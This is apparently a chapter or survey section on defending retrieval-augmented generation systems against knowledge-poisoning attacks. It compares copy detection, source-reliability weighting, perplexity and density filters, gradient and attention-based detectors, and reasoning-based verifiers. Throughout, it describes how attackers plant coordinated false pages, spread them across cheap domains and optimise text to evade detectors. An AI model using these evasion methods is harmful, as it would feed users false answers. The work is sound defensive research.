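Two accurate sources will usually agree even if neither copied the other, so agreement on correct facts is weak evidence of copying. A shared error is stronger evidence, because independent sources seldom make the same one. Teachers use the same reasoning when they find the same odd mistake in two exam papers.

Dong and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose two sources share t true values and f false ones, and disagree on d others. Then the odds that one depends on the other are

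α/(1 − α) · [(1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε)]ᵗ · [(cn + ε − cε)/ε]ᶠ · (1 − c)ᵈ

Here α is the prior probability of copying, ε is the error rate of an independent source, n is the number of possible false values, and c is the share of a copier's values that it copies. In their main test on real data, they set α and ε to 0.2, n to 100 and c to 0.8. With these settings, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by five.

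The formula requires knowing which values are false, but identifying false values requires knowing which sources copied, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two. In the example of the five scientists, it initially assigns a high probability of copying, 0.87, to the two better sources also, because they agree on three values. That probability falls to 0.18 once the algorithm classifies those values as true, while the probabilities for the three sources that share errors stay at 0.97 or above. This version gets four scientists right, and a version that also estimates each source's accuracy gets all five.

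A suspected copier keeps part of its vote, since it may have checked some facts itself. The system takes the sources that give the same answer in order and multiplies each one's vote by (1 − cP) for every earlier source, where P is the probability of dependence between the two. If the three planted pages in Case B certainly depend on one another and c is 0.8, their votes are 1, 0.2 and 0.04, for a total of 1.24. The two honest pages win with two votes, even before the system considers accuracy.

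Detecting copies matters even more when a question has many possible wrong answers. For that case, Dong and colleagues change the weight of a source with accuracy A to

ln(nA / (1 − A))

With one possible wrong answer, this is the same as the log-odds weight. With 100 possible wrong years, the two honest pages in Case B total 13.6, and three pages with an accuracy of only 0.6 total 15.0, so 1937 wins. The calculation is sound if the three pages are independent, because three mediocre sources would rarely give the same wrong year by chance. But an attacker who plants the same year on three pages gets the same total, even though those pages are not independent. The wrong year wins in this case whenever there are more than 24 possible wrong years, so for most questions about dates, names or places, good weights alone would not protect the honest answer.

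Dong and colleagues tested their algorithms on 24,364 book listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with the correct authors |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Accuracy of sources only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| Accuracy and copy detection | 87% |
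| The same, with credit for similar answers | 89% |

Some of TruthFinder's gain came from giving partial credit to similar author lists. Without that feature it scored 71%, no better than a simple vote. Size and popularity were poor guides to reliability. A vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores got the authors right for 58% of the books.

In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, the methods that weighed accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote, though they did better than one on the bookstore data. The harm from ignoring copying therefore depends on how much copying there is and which sources are copied, both of which the attacker chooses in a corpus under attack.

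Copy detection needs sources with long, overlapping records, so it works better on established sites that repeat one another than on new pages. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. A new website with one planted page shares only a single claim with the other planted sites, and that claim counts as a shared mistake only if the system already rates 1932 as the more likely answer.

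### RA-RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) brought truth discovery into RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Their system, RA-RAG, estimates each source's reliability in advance without human fact-checking, then uses the estimates to choose sources and weigh their answers.

1. The system divides the corpus by source and generates a set of fact-checking questions from the documents.
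2. It searches each source separately, and the reader answers every question from each source alone. A second model checks whether the documents support the answer. If they don't, the system changes the answer to "I don't know".
3. It groups answers that mean the same thing. Every source starts with a weight of one, and for each question the system provisionally accepts the answer with the highest total weight.
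4. It sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out "I don't know". With N sources, a source of reliability r gets the new weight Nr − 1.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until the weights settle or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.
6. When a user asks a question, the system goes down the list of sources from the most reliable, stops when four have given a relevant answer, and takes a weighted vote of those four.

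One test question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* begins. Two sources give November 2018, one gives November 2017, and three give no answer. RA-RAG estimates the reliability of the two 2018 sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and of the 2017 source at 0.89, so the 2017 answer wins by 4.34 to 1.48. That answer is correct, but outlier suppression would have removed it.

These weights increase linearly with reliability, so they favour good sources less strongly than log-odds do. In Case B, with five sources, the two honest pages have a reliability of 0.9 and a total weight of 7, while the three planted pages have a reliability of 0.6 and a total weight of 6. If the planted pages' reliability has reached 0.8, their total weight is 9 and they outweigh the honest pages.

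The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with nine simulated sources and Llama-3-8B as the reader. An honest source gave true information 90% of the time and an adversarial one 10% of the time. Each source had relevant documents for about 60% of the questions. The last column shows the accuracy of a weighted vote with weights based on the sources' true reliabilities.

| Adversarial sources | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | Equal vote of sources | RA-RAG | Known reliabilities |
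|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 67.6% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 of 9 | 50.3% | 54.0% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 40.9% | 36.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 20.1% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG starts with a vote, yet it did almost as well as it would have with perfect knowledge of the sources, even when seven of the nine were adversarial. This was possible because the honest sources agreed with one another, while the adversaries seldom gave the same false answer. Hwang and colleagues had built each source separately and drawn its false answers at random from nine wrong ones per question.

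Coordinated poisoning reverses this. If the seven adversaries had given the same false answers, they would have won the first vote on most questions. RA-RAG would then have rated them as reliable and the two honest sources as unreliable, and each further round would have reinforced the mistake. The experiments show that RA-RAG can find good sources among many unrelated bad ones, but they don't test it against a coordinated attack. RA-RAG also lacks copy detection, the step that made the most difference in the bookstore test.

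With 1,000 sources and GPT-4o-mini, consulting only a few sources cut the method's model calls from 1,000 to about nine per question, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the method chose the four most reliable sources without checking that they had relevant information.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. For two politicians, the estimates were 0.175 and 0.539, while PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, gave 0.165 and 0.606. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660, compared with 0.738 when they checked the posts by hand. These are good results, although claims that PolitiFact has already examined are among the easiest to check by searching the news. The researchers expect specialised subjects to be harder, where there are few other sources to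 compare.

### Leaving the judgement to the language model

A simpler design would tell the language model who published each document and let it decide how much weight to give each one. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models given conflicting claims labelled with different sources favoured those from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media accounts.

Models often switched to a less credible source's claim when it appeared more than once, and instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem. This work tested 13 open-weight models, according to the summary in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026). The paper also describes an experiment in which several paraphrases of one argument outweighed separate pieces of support for another. An attacker who plants five rewordings of a false claim therefore has some advantage with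 the model that reads the documents, even if no part of the system counts votes.

*Whose Facts Win?* reports that a fine-tuned model, given a prompt about credibility, learned to disregard repetition and kept its original preferences between sources. The paper acknowledges that deleting the repeated text would also have worked in the experiment.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* proposes grouping the retrieved records before they reach the language model, so that the grouping controls how much influence repeated evidence has. The system doesn't work out which records belong together, so the grouping has to be supplied from outside.

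Asking a model to judge the trustworthiness of sources has shown little benefit so far. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the retrieved documents before gpt-oss-20b rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. The documents were not poisoned, so the result is limited evidence about attacks, but a gain of 0.16 points gives little reason to rely on the method.

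### Cheap identities

Counting sources instead of documents stops an attacker who publishes five pages on one site, but the attacker can respond by spreading the pages across five sites.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, where work is spread for protection across many computers that are supposed to belong to different people. He proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one participant can pose as several, except under conditions no large network could meet.

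A network could require every participant to solve a hard puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pose as ten members. If participants don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time, the attacker can solve them one after another and create as many identities as it likes. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because an attacker who controls as many accepted identities as the network requires to vouch for a newcomer can use them to admit an unlimited number of others.

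Websites are easier to multiply than computers, because anyone can buy a domain name and one buyer can own hundreds. Suppose a system gives unknown sites a reliability of 0.6. Each then has a log-odds weight of 0.41, so eleven of them outweigh the two honest pages in Case B. If the system lowers the starting value to 0.51, the attacker needs 110 sites, which is more work but still possible for someone who generates pages automatically. An unknown site has zero weight only if it starts at exactly 0.5, and then any number of them adds nothing to the total.

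But then an honest newcomer has no influence either. A museum that put its archives online last month may hold the only document with the right year, as in Case C, but the system would ignore that document until the museum had built up a track record. This would happen slowly, because no other source can confirm most of the claims in a specialised archive.

Search engines offer one way around this, since they already try to judge sites, and ReliabilityRAG uses search rank partly for that reason. Another way is to appoint an authority. A third system named *TrustRAG*, by Liu, Che and Li of Fudan University, has committees of experts score each document before anyone can use it, and combines their hidden votes into a trust score that outsiders can verify. Liu and colleagues state that a high score means the committee endorsed the document, not that it is true. They also assume that most members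 of each committee are honest. This approach could suit hospitals or courts, which know who their experts are, but committees can't review the whole web.

### Borrowed and accumulated trust

Attackers can plant pages on sites that have good reputations but accept contributions from almost anyone, such as Wikipedia, question-and-answer forums and code repositories. If the system treats the whole site as one source, it judges a planted page by the reputation that honest contributors built. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by allowing a source to be as small as a single account. However, most accounts have posted too little for anyone to estimate their reliability, so the system again has to decide how much to trust unfamiliar sources, and attackers can open new accounts for free.

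A patient attacker can also build up a good record and then exploit it once. Dong and colleagues simulated this with 25 ordinary sources, only five independent, and counted how many false sources it took to change accepted facts. In a crude attack, where every false source copied all of its data from one original, even 1,000 false sources could not change a single fact, because the algorithm detected the copies and discounted them.

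Attackers who varied their data did much better. Their original source was right about everything except the targeted facts, and the copiers took 80% of their values from it and filled in the rest at random. Four false sources were then enough to change one fact, but changing five took more than 700, because each extra shared falsehood made the copying easier to detect. The algorithm therefore protects a database against widespread falsification much better than it protects the answer to a single question chosen by the attacker, as in PoisonedRAG.

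A reliable source can start giving false answers if someone steals its password. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that RA-RAG estimates reliability offline, so a hacked account keeps its old weight until the next update. They suggest updating the estimates continuously, which would shorten the delay. Even then, a system that estimates reliability from past answers would have to receive some false ones before it lowered the source's weight.

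## The view that a too-perfect match gives itself away

On this view, writing a page to change the answer to one question leaves traces in the text. A museum writes its page about a harbour bridge for many readers, so it covers the designer, the cost and the traffic as well as the year the bridge opened. An attacker needs a page that reaches the top of the results for a single question and then changes the answer. The wording of that page may be odd, the page may match the question more closely than honest pages do, or the match may depend on a handful of words that the attacker added.

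A defence that looks for these traces examines each document separately, so it doesn't matter how many other documents agree. In principle, it works as well when the planted pages are the majority (Case B of the bridge example) as when there is only one (Case A). It also needs no record of who published what. But an attacker can avoid some of the traces, and some legitimate pages have them too.

### Odd wording

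Attacks that search for words by calculation often produce strings that no person would write. A language model can detect them because it assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where n is the number of words (strictly, tokens). A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 30 equally likely words.

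Pathmanathan and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of clean passages from Natural Questions and of poisoned documents from several attacks.

| Retriever under attack | Honest text | Words found by gradient search | Question copied into the text | Fluent paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 143 | 989 | 119 | 74 |
| ANCE | 143 | 5,726 | 119 | 74 |
| Multilingual E5 | 143 | 113 | 119 | 74 |
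| GTE Large | 143 | 224 | 119 | 74 |

A perplexity limit could easily catch the documents optimised against ANCE. It would miss the planted text in the last two columns, which has lower perplexity than the honest text. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and it tends to choose words to which another language model assigns high probability.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of planted documents caught against the share of honest ones wrongly flagged. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted document looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. If a detector flags text with high perplexity, but the planted document has the higher perplexity in only one pair out of four, the AUC is 0.25, which is worse than guessing. The defender could raise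 the AUC to 0.75 by flagging fluent text instead, but would then discard well-written honest pages, and an attacker could evade detection by adding a few clumsy phrases.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that removes the highest-perplexity passage from each list of ten. With Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, the filter reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 31.0% to 17.6%. It did not help against PoisonedRAG, whose success rate was 30.0% without the filter and 31.6% with it. Against RAG Paradox, another attack that plants false information, the filter raised the success rate from 41.4% to 55.2%, presumably because it removed legitimate passages and left fewer of them alongside the planted one.

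The limit is also hard to set. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, also used GPT-2 to measure unpoisoned Natural Questions passages and found an average perplexity of 28.4, about a fifth of the figure Pathmanathan and colleagues report. Qian's limit of 50 would reject a typical passage from Pathmanathan and colleagues' measurements. Differences in how the two studies prepared the text may explain the gap, but a defender can't copy a limit from one system to another.

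RAGuard, by Cheng and colleagues (2025), refines the idea by measuring perplexity chunk by chunk, since an inserted string can be odd while the rest of the document reads normally. It also retrieves more texts than usual, to raise the share of honest ones, and flags texts that are too similar to one another. The similarity check can catch an attacker who plants several texts for one question, but a single fluent document would pass both checks.

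### Matching the question too closely

If odd wording is an unreliable sign of poisoning, a defence can instead use how closely each passage matches the question. Choudhary and colleagues tested a very simple version that removes the passage ranked highest by a second relevance model, ColBERTv2. With Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 30.0% to 10.0% on the multiple-choice questions, from 23.4% to 5.0% on RealtimeQA's short-answer questions and from 9.2% to 5.0% on Natural Questions. These drops imply that planted passages often match the question best.

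The trouble is that this rule removes the most relevant passage from every list, including lists without a planted passage. A fixed limit on the similarity score would leave most lists unchanged, but it would still remove honest pages. Suppose a harbour authority's FAQ page asks "What year did the harbour bridge open?" and answers in one sentence. That page matches the question about as closely as a page can. Retrievers rank documents by the same quantity that the attacker maximises, so the pages above any cut-off include the best honest answers. Sung and colleagues ran into this problem when their filter for documents that repeat the query halved the quality of ordinary searches on one collection.

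FilterRAG, a defence that Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose, looks for documents crowded with words from both the question and the answer. A small language model first answers the question from each document alone. The system then calculates

density = (occurrences in the document of words from the question or answer) / (number of different words in the document)

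Words with similar meanings count as matches. The system discards any document with a density of 0.2 or more. A history of the harbour with 100 different words and eight matches has a density of 0.08, so the system keeps it. The FAQ page might read "What year did the harbour bridge open? The harbour bridge opened in 1932." Nearly all of its 13 words match, and only ten of them are different, so its density is above 1 and the system discards it.

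With GPT-4 as the reader, FilterRAG reportedly reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on MS MARCO from 82% to 9%. The filtered system's accuracy was 84.0%, close to the 85.1% of a system with no planted documents. A variant that feeds the density, the perplexity and two other measurements to a trained classifier had an attack success rate of 6% and an accuracy of 84.9%.

The limit has to be just right, though.

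| Density limit | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28.0% |

The test conditions also favoured the filter. Edemacu and colleagues set up each question so that two of the four retrieved documents were planted, and they passed two to the reader. With half the documents planted, a filter that removes half can be nearly perfect. In a real system most lists contain no planted documents, and the experiments don't show how many genuine documents FilterRAG would remove from those.

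### A match that depends on a few words

An attacker who wants to promote an irrelevant document can add words that bring it closer to the question. Removing those words should weaken the match sharply. RAGMask, the companion to Pathmanathan and colleagues' RAGPart, searches for such words.

1. The system retrieves more documents than it needs.
2. It divides each document into short stretches of m tokens, hides one stretch at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question.
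3. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by at least a set amount δ, it deletes that stretch.
4. It ranks the edited documents again and keeps the best.

If each stretch is ten tokens long, 20 candidates of 100 tokens each require 200 extra encoder calculations. This is manageable because encoders are much smaller than the language models that write answers.

On Natural Questions, RAGMask cut the share of questions for which a planted paraphrase was retrieved from 70–91% to 4–8%, depending on the retriever. It also lowered performance on ordinary searches by 9 to 20 percentage points, a smaller drop than RAGPart caused. However, Pathmanathan and colleagues used different settings for the two measurements, with ten-token stretches for the protection and single tokens for the drop in performance.

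In their tests with ten-token stretches on FiQA, a set of finance questions, the retriever without a defence found a relevant document for 74% of questions and a planted one for 95%. With δ at 0.01, those figures fell to 66% and 7%. With δ at 0.05, the retriever found relevant documents almost as often as it did without a defence, for 73% of questions, but it also found planted documents for 28%. With δ at 0.1, it found planted documents for 49%.

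This trade-off arises because genuine matches can also depend on a few words. If an engineer's biography mentions the bridge in one sentence, hiding that sentence will sharply lower the biography's similarity to the question, and RAGMask may delete the only part that gives the year. Like RAGPart, RAGMask can't stop a page that is false but on topic throughout. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can stop such a page, because retrievers learn only to recognise what a text is about.

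Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for the same weakness without editing the text. Their system compares the question with each candidate document 20 times, each time randomly hiding some of the document's words and switching off parts of the encoder. In each run it calculates a gradient, which shows how the similarity score would respond to small changes in one layer of the encoder. When the match rests on the whole document, the gradients should point in much the same direction. When it rests on a few words, the gradient should change whenever those words are hidden. The measure of agreement across R runs is

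consistency = ‖(g₁ + … + g_R)/R‖ / √((‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_R‖²)/R)

where g₁ to g_R are the gradients. If all the gradients are identical, the consistency is 1. If the gradient disappears in half of the runs because the crucial words are hidden, it is 0.71. ProGRank turns this into a penalty of −ln(0.71), or about 0.35, adds a second penalty for how far the least stable runs stray from the average, and subtracts a weighted total from the document's score.

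ProGRank penalises unstable documents throughout the list, although its weight is meant to limit the penalty to contenders for the top places. The weight should be near one for high-scoring documents and near zero for the rest. But the scores are cosine similarities, and the formula gives a weight of 0.57 to a document 0.3 above the chosen centre and 0.43 to one 0.3 below it. Even with a weight of a half, a penalty of 0.35 lowers a score by about 0.17, more than the usual gap between competing documents in the earlier examples.

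The reranking was very effective against the attacks in the paper. Averaged over three attacks, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer on 76% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset, according to a language model acting as judge. With ProGRank the rate was zero on all three datasets, and string matching found at most 3.3%. When Yin and colleagues optimised the planted texts to evade ProGRank, the judged rate rose only to between 1.6% and 3.4%. The defence took 4.7 seconds per question. (A different RAGuard, by Kolhe and colleagues, took 118 seconds in the same comparison because it repeatedly leaves out one document and checks the result.)

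Stopping the attacks did not restore most of the correct answers. ProGRank's accuracy under attack was 38% to 45%, and on Natural Questions it scored 38% against GRADA's 57%. On unpoisoned HotpotQA lists, ProGRank lowered the answer score from 0.44 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues used the version of PoisonedRAG that optimises words against the retriever's gradients, which produces the kind of text most likely to be unstable. They do not claim that all planted passages are unstable, and their results give little reason to expect protection from false passages written in ordinary language.

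### Three checks in sequence

*TRIS* combines three tests on the theory that an attacker will find it hard to pass all of them. The first clusters the documents using a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. The second compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each remaining document, which catches attackers who paste the question at the top of a planted text. The third is a consistency check in which a language model answers the question without documents, then summarises what each document claims. It rejects a document only if the document strongly contradicts its answer and shows no sign of being a legitimate update, and it keeps any document it is unsure about.

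The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with 50 retrieved documents, five planted texts per question and GPT-3.5-turbo as the reader. Some figures for optimised texts are approximate because some calls to the model failed.

| Checks in use | Planted text repeats the question | Planted text optimised against the retriever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
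| Overlap with the question | 4% | 71% |
| Consistency | 68% | 71% |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and consistency | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

Almost all of the protection against the simpler attack comes from noticing the copied question. An attacker can avoid detection by paraphrasing the question, and the paper tests this. Paraphrasing barely lowered the planted texts' rankings, with an average of 4.97 of the five still among the top 50, and the overlap check removed about one document per hundred questions. The attack then succeeded on 32% of questions with the consistency check off and 15% with it on. The consistency check also raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

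So the most effective defence in this test was comparing documents with the language model's existing knowledge, while looking for traces of optimisation helped little. That knowledge has gaps, as it does for the similar check in Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the consistency check abstained every time, which at least avoids deleting legitimate news reports.

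The paper also reports that clustering with the retriever's own embeddings instead of a second model's made no significant difference, with success rates of 33% and 32% on Natural Questions.

### Rare poison and false alarms

Detection rates are much less impressive when honest documents outnumber planted ones by thousands to one. The Natural Questions corpus in PoisonedRAG has 2,681,468 honest passages, and planting five texts for each of 100 questions would add only 500. Suppose a detector catches 90% of planted texts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, which would be better than most of the detectors here.

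| | Passages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 500 | 450 |
| Honest | 2,681,468 | about 26,800 |

Only about one flagged passage in 60 is planted. An administrator who deleted everything flagged would lose nearly 27,000 honest passages to remove 450 planted ones, and one who checked each by hand would probably give up before finding many. For half of the flagged passages to be planted, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one honest passage in 6,000.

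The general formula is

share of alarms that are genuine = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

where r is the share of documents that are planted, d is the share of planted documents caught, and f is the share of honest documents wrongly flagged. In FilterRAG's tests r was 0.5. With the same detector as above, 99% of alarms would then be genuine.

Checking only the retrieved documents helps, because planted texts are far more common near the top of the results for their target question than in the corpus as a whole. But attackers don't target most questions. If one question in 1,000 has a single planted text among its ten retrieved documents, the planted share r is still only one in 10,000, and fewer than 1% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

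How much this matters depends on what the system does with a passage it flags. Deleting a page from the corpus affects everyone who might need it. Leaving out one of ten passages for one question often changes nothing, especially if several others give the same answer, but it can change the result if the omitted passage is the only one with the answer.

### Planted text made to look ordinary

SilentRetrieval, the attack in Qian's paper, tests these detectors with text designed to avoid the traces. It creates each planted document by adding a false claim to a genuine passage on the subject, matching the passage's style and keeping the perplexity of the result within a limit. With one planted document per question in a corpus of 361,000 Natural Questions passages, the document reached the top ten results for 84.6% of questions, and Llama-2-7B-Chat endorsed the false answer for 57.5%.

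Qian's perplexity check, with a limit of 50, caught 94.2% of documents from Zhong and colleagues' attack but only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's. About 95% of honest passages in the same corpus have a perplexity below 48.6, so the check wrongly flags up to about 5% of honest text. Against SilentRetrieval, it is therefore barely better than flagging passages at random. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught 14.2% of SilentRetrieval's documents, and a detector that measures how far a document's embedding lies from those of normal documents caught 31.6%.

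The same perplexity check caught 78.6% of PoisonedRAG's texts, which seems to conflict with perplexity's poor results elsewhere. Qian's versions of the texts had an average perplexity of 413 and each took 12 minutes to produce, so they were probably optimised word by word, unlike the fluent texts that Choudhary and colleagues used.

People also had trouble spotting SilentRetrieval's documents. Ten annotators with research experience in natural language processing rated 150 documents of each kind. By their combined ratings, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents were suspicious, compared with 7.3% of unpoisoned documents and 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's.

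Qian then tested defences that change the ranking. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and a document together, which gives a more precise relevance score than comparing two embeddings.

| Retrieval method | Planted document in the top ten | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dense only | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Dense with reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid of dense and BM25 | 79.2% | 52.3% |
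| Hybrid with reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% |

The hybrid made much less difference here than on Thornton's security corpus. SilentRetrieval starts from a genuine passage about the right subject, so it probably keeps many of the words that BM25 counts. Rerankers have a similar difficulty because they score documents by relevance, and the planted document is relevant. A reranker ten times as large lowered the top-ten figure for dense retrieval only from 73.2% to 68.4%, and when Qian optimised the documents against the smaller reranker as well, the figure rose to 79.4%.

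Voting worked better than any of these rankings. With a majority vote over ten isolated documents, the attack succeeded on 31.4% of questions. Adding the hybrid and the reranker brought this down to 21.3%, but responses took 11 times as long as usual. Qian did not measure the effect on clean accuracy, which the earlier results for voting suggest could be considerable.

### The influence a planted document needs

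Choudhary and colleagues suggest a defense against attacks like SilentRetrieval. A planted document has to change the model's answer, however ordinary it looks. If one passage in ten overrides the other nine, it must affect the model more than an honest passage would. A defender with access to the model's internals may be able to detect this effect, which careful wording can't easily hide.

They define stealth through a game with three players.

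1. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves the top k documents from the clean corpus.
2. The attacker, who knows the whole system, writes planted documents for up to a fraction ε of the k places. The arbiter retrieves a second list with these documents in the corpus.
3. The arbiter gives the defender the question and both lists in random order.
4. The defender guesses which list contains planted documents.

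The defender's advantage is the distance between its probability of winning and one half. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computing time can achieve an advantage greater than τ. A perfectly stealthy attack has τ = 0, so no such defender can do better than random guessing.

The defender compares two lists of passages, one of which is poisoned. For each list, it averages the reader's attention weights over all layers, adds up the attention from the answer's words to each passage, and converts the totals to percentages. In a list of ten clean passages, each should get roughly 10%. The defender picks the list whose percentages vary more as the poisoned one. It was correct in 78% of the attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system.

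A real system has only one list, so it needs a fixed limit on the variation. The attention-variance filter calculates the variance of the attention percentages and, if it is above 26.2, removes the passage with the most attention. It repeats this until the variance is low enough or it has removed the maximum number of planted passages the defender expects. If nine of ten passages get equal attention, the tenth triggers the filter when it gets more than about 25% of the total.

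The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rate with one planted passage among ten from Wikipedia. The filter here counts only the five tokens in each passage that get the most attention, so that long passages don't score higher just for being long. GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, so Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B's instead.

| Reader | Questions | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | Attention filter |
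|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 75.0% | 25.0% | 14.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 50.4% | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | HotpotQA | 65.6% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 48.0% | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 58.4% | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 34.6% | 4.8% | 6.8% |

The filter did better than keyword voting on HotpotQA, where answers often need two passages, but worse on Natural Questions. It runs the reader model far fewer times than voting does, and the two methods can be combined. In tests with Google results, a system that filtered first and then voted had an average attack success rate of 1.2%.

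Choudhary and colleagues put the average loss of clean accuracy at 4 to 6 points. At the setting in the table, the two open models lost 9 to 16 points, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. They had chosen the limit of 26.2 for a version that counts every token, which may account for some of the loss. The filter also removed a passage from about 24% of lists with no planted passages. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, there would be about 240 unnecessary removals for every attacked question. They accept this because one honest passage out of ten is seldom essential.

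According to the paper, the argument about influence holds only under three conditions. Planted passages must be a minority. In Case B, the three planted pages would share the attention, so none of them might stand out. At least two honest passages must support the right answer, since a single one could attract most of the attention itself. The attack must also aim at a particular answer, because the signal comes from words in the passage that match the answer.

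Attackers can also reduce the signal. Choudhary and colleagues optimised planted passages to produce the false answer while spreading attention more evenly, and tested them on 20 questions per dataset. These passages succeeded against the filter 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The attacker needed the honest passages and full access to the model, and a single planted passage could take five hours to compute. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a method that needs less computing exists, or whether an attacker could hide a passage's influence from every practical defender.

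Attention is also only a rough measure of influence, as they acknowledge, and a page's influence on the answer is not evidence that the page is false. In Case C, a reader that correctly accepted the lone correction would probably give it most of the attention, so the filter could remove the only page with the right year.

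## The view that the system should reason about conflicts and show its reasons

In Case A of the bridge example, an attacker planted the lone page that gives 1937, while in Case C that page is an honest correction. A filter based on counts, distances or perplexity can easily get the same numbers for both. On this view, a defence has to compare the claims themselves, because the pages differ in what they claim and the support they give. The correction might cite the harbour authority's notice of the opening ceremony, while the planted page might cite a report that doesn't exist.

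The system should also record why it rejected a page. An administrator can compare a reason such as "This page gives 1937 and cites no source, while three others give 1932" with the five pages and overrule it, but a similarity score of 0.83 gives them nothing to check. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026) add in *Ranking Free RAG* that if a system can't explain how it chose its evidence, its owners can't tell when an attacker has influenced the choice.

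ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph already provides a simple explanation by showing which pages disagree. Other systems go further by writing criteria for good evidence, mapping how claims support or contradict one another, removing a document to see whether the answer changes, or tracing a wrong answer back to its source.

### Criteria and written reasons

METEORA, a system Saxena and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, has a language model describe what good evidence should contain before it receives any documents. For the bridge question, the model might write that the evidence should give an opening date and connect it to a ceremony or the first day of traffic.

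To train the model, they use questions whose correct passages are already known. The model writes several descriptions for each question. A description counts as preferred if it leads the system to the correct passage and as dispreferred if it leads to a wrong one. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

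Here w is the preferred description and l is the less preferred one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a description, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training. The quantity falls as the model makes w more likely and l less likely than they were originally. Nobody has to grade the descriptions by hand.

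METEORA first selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the descriptions, cutting off the list at the first unusually large drop in similarity. A second language model, the verifier, then reads each selected passage together with the same descriptions and with summaries of the passages it has already accepted. It rejects a passage only if it is more than 90% confident that the passage contradicts well-known facts, contradicts an accepted passage or fails the written criteria.

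The first stage is another similarity ranking, so planted pages about the bridge would probably pass it. In Case A, a verifier that has accepted an honest page can reject the planted one for contradicting it. In Case B, if the verifier reads a planted page first and accepts it, the honest pages then contradict the accepted evidence.

Saxena and colleagues tested METEORA on six collections of legal, financial and academic documents. For 30% of the questions, they inserted false text into documents that also contained the right evidence. METEORA's F1 score for detecting this text ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, well above the perplexity filter's 0.06 to 0.15, but even a score of 0.5 means many missed passages or false alarms. The verifier rarely discarded useful evidence. On average, the system found 94% of the relevant passages without the verifier and 93% with it.

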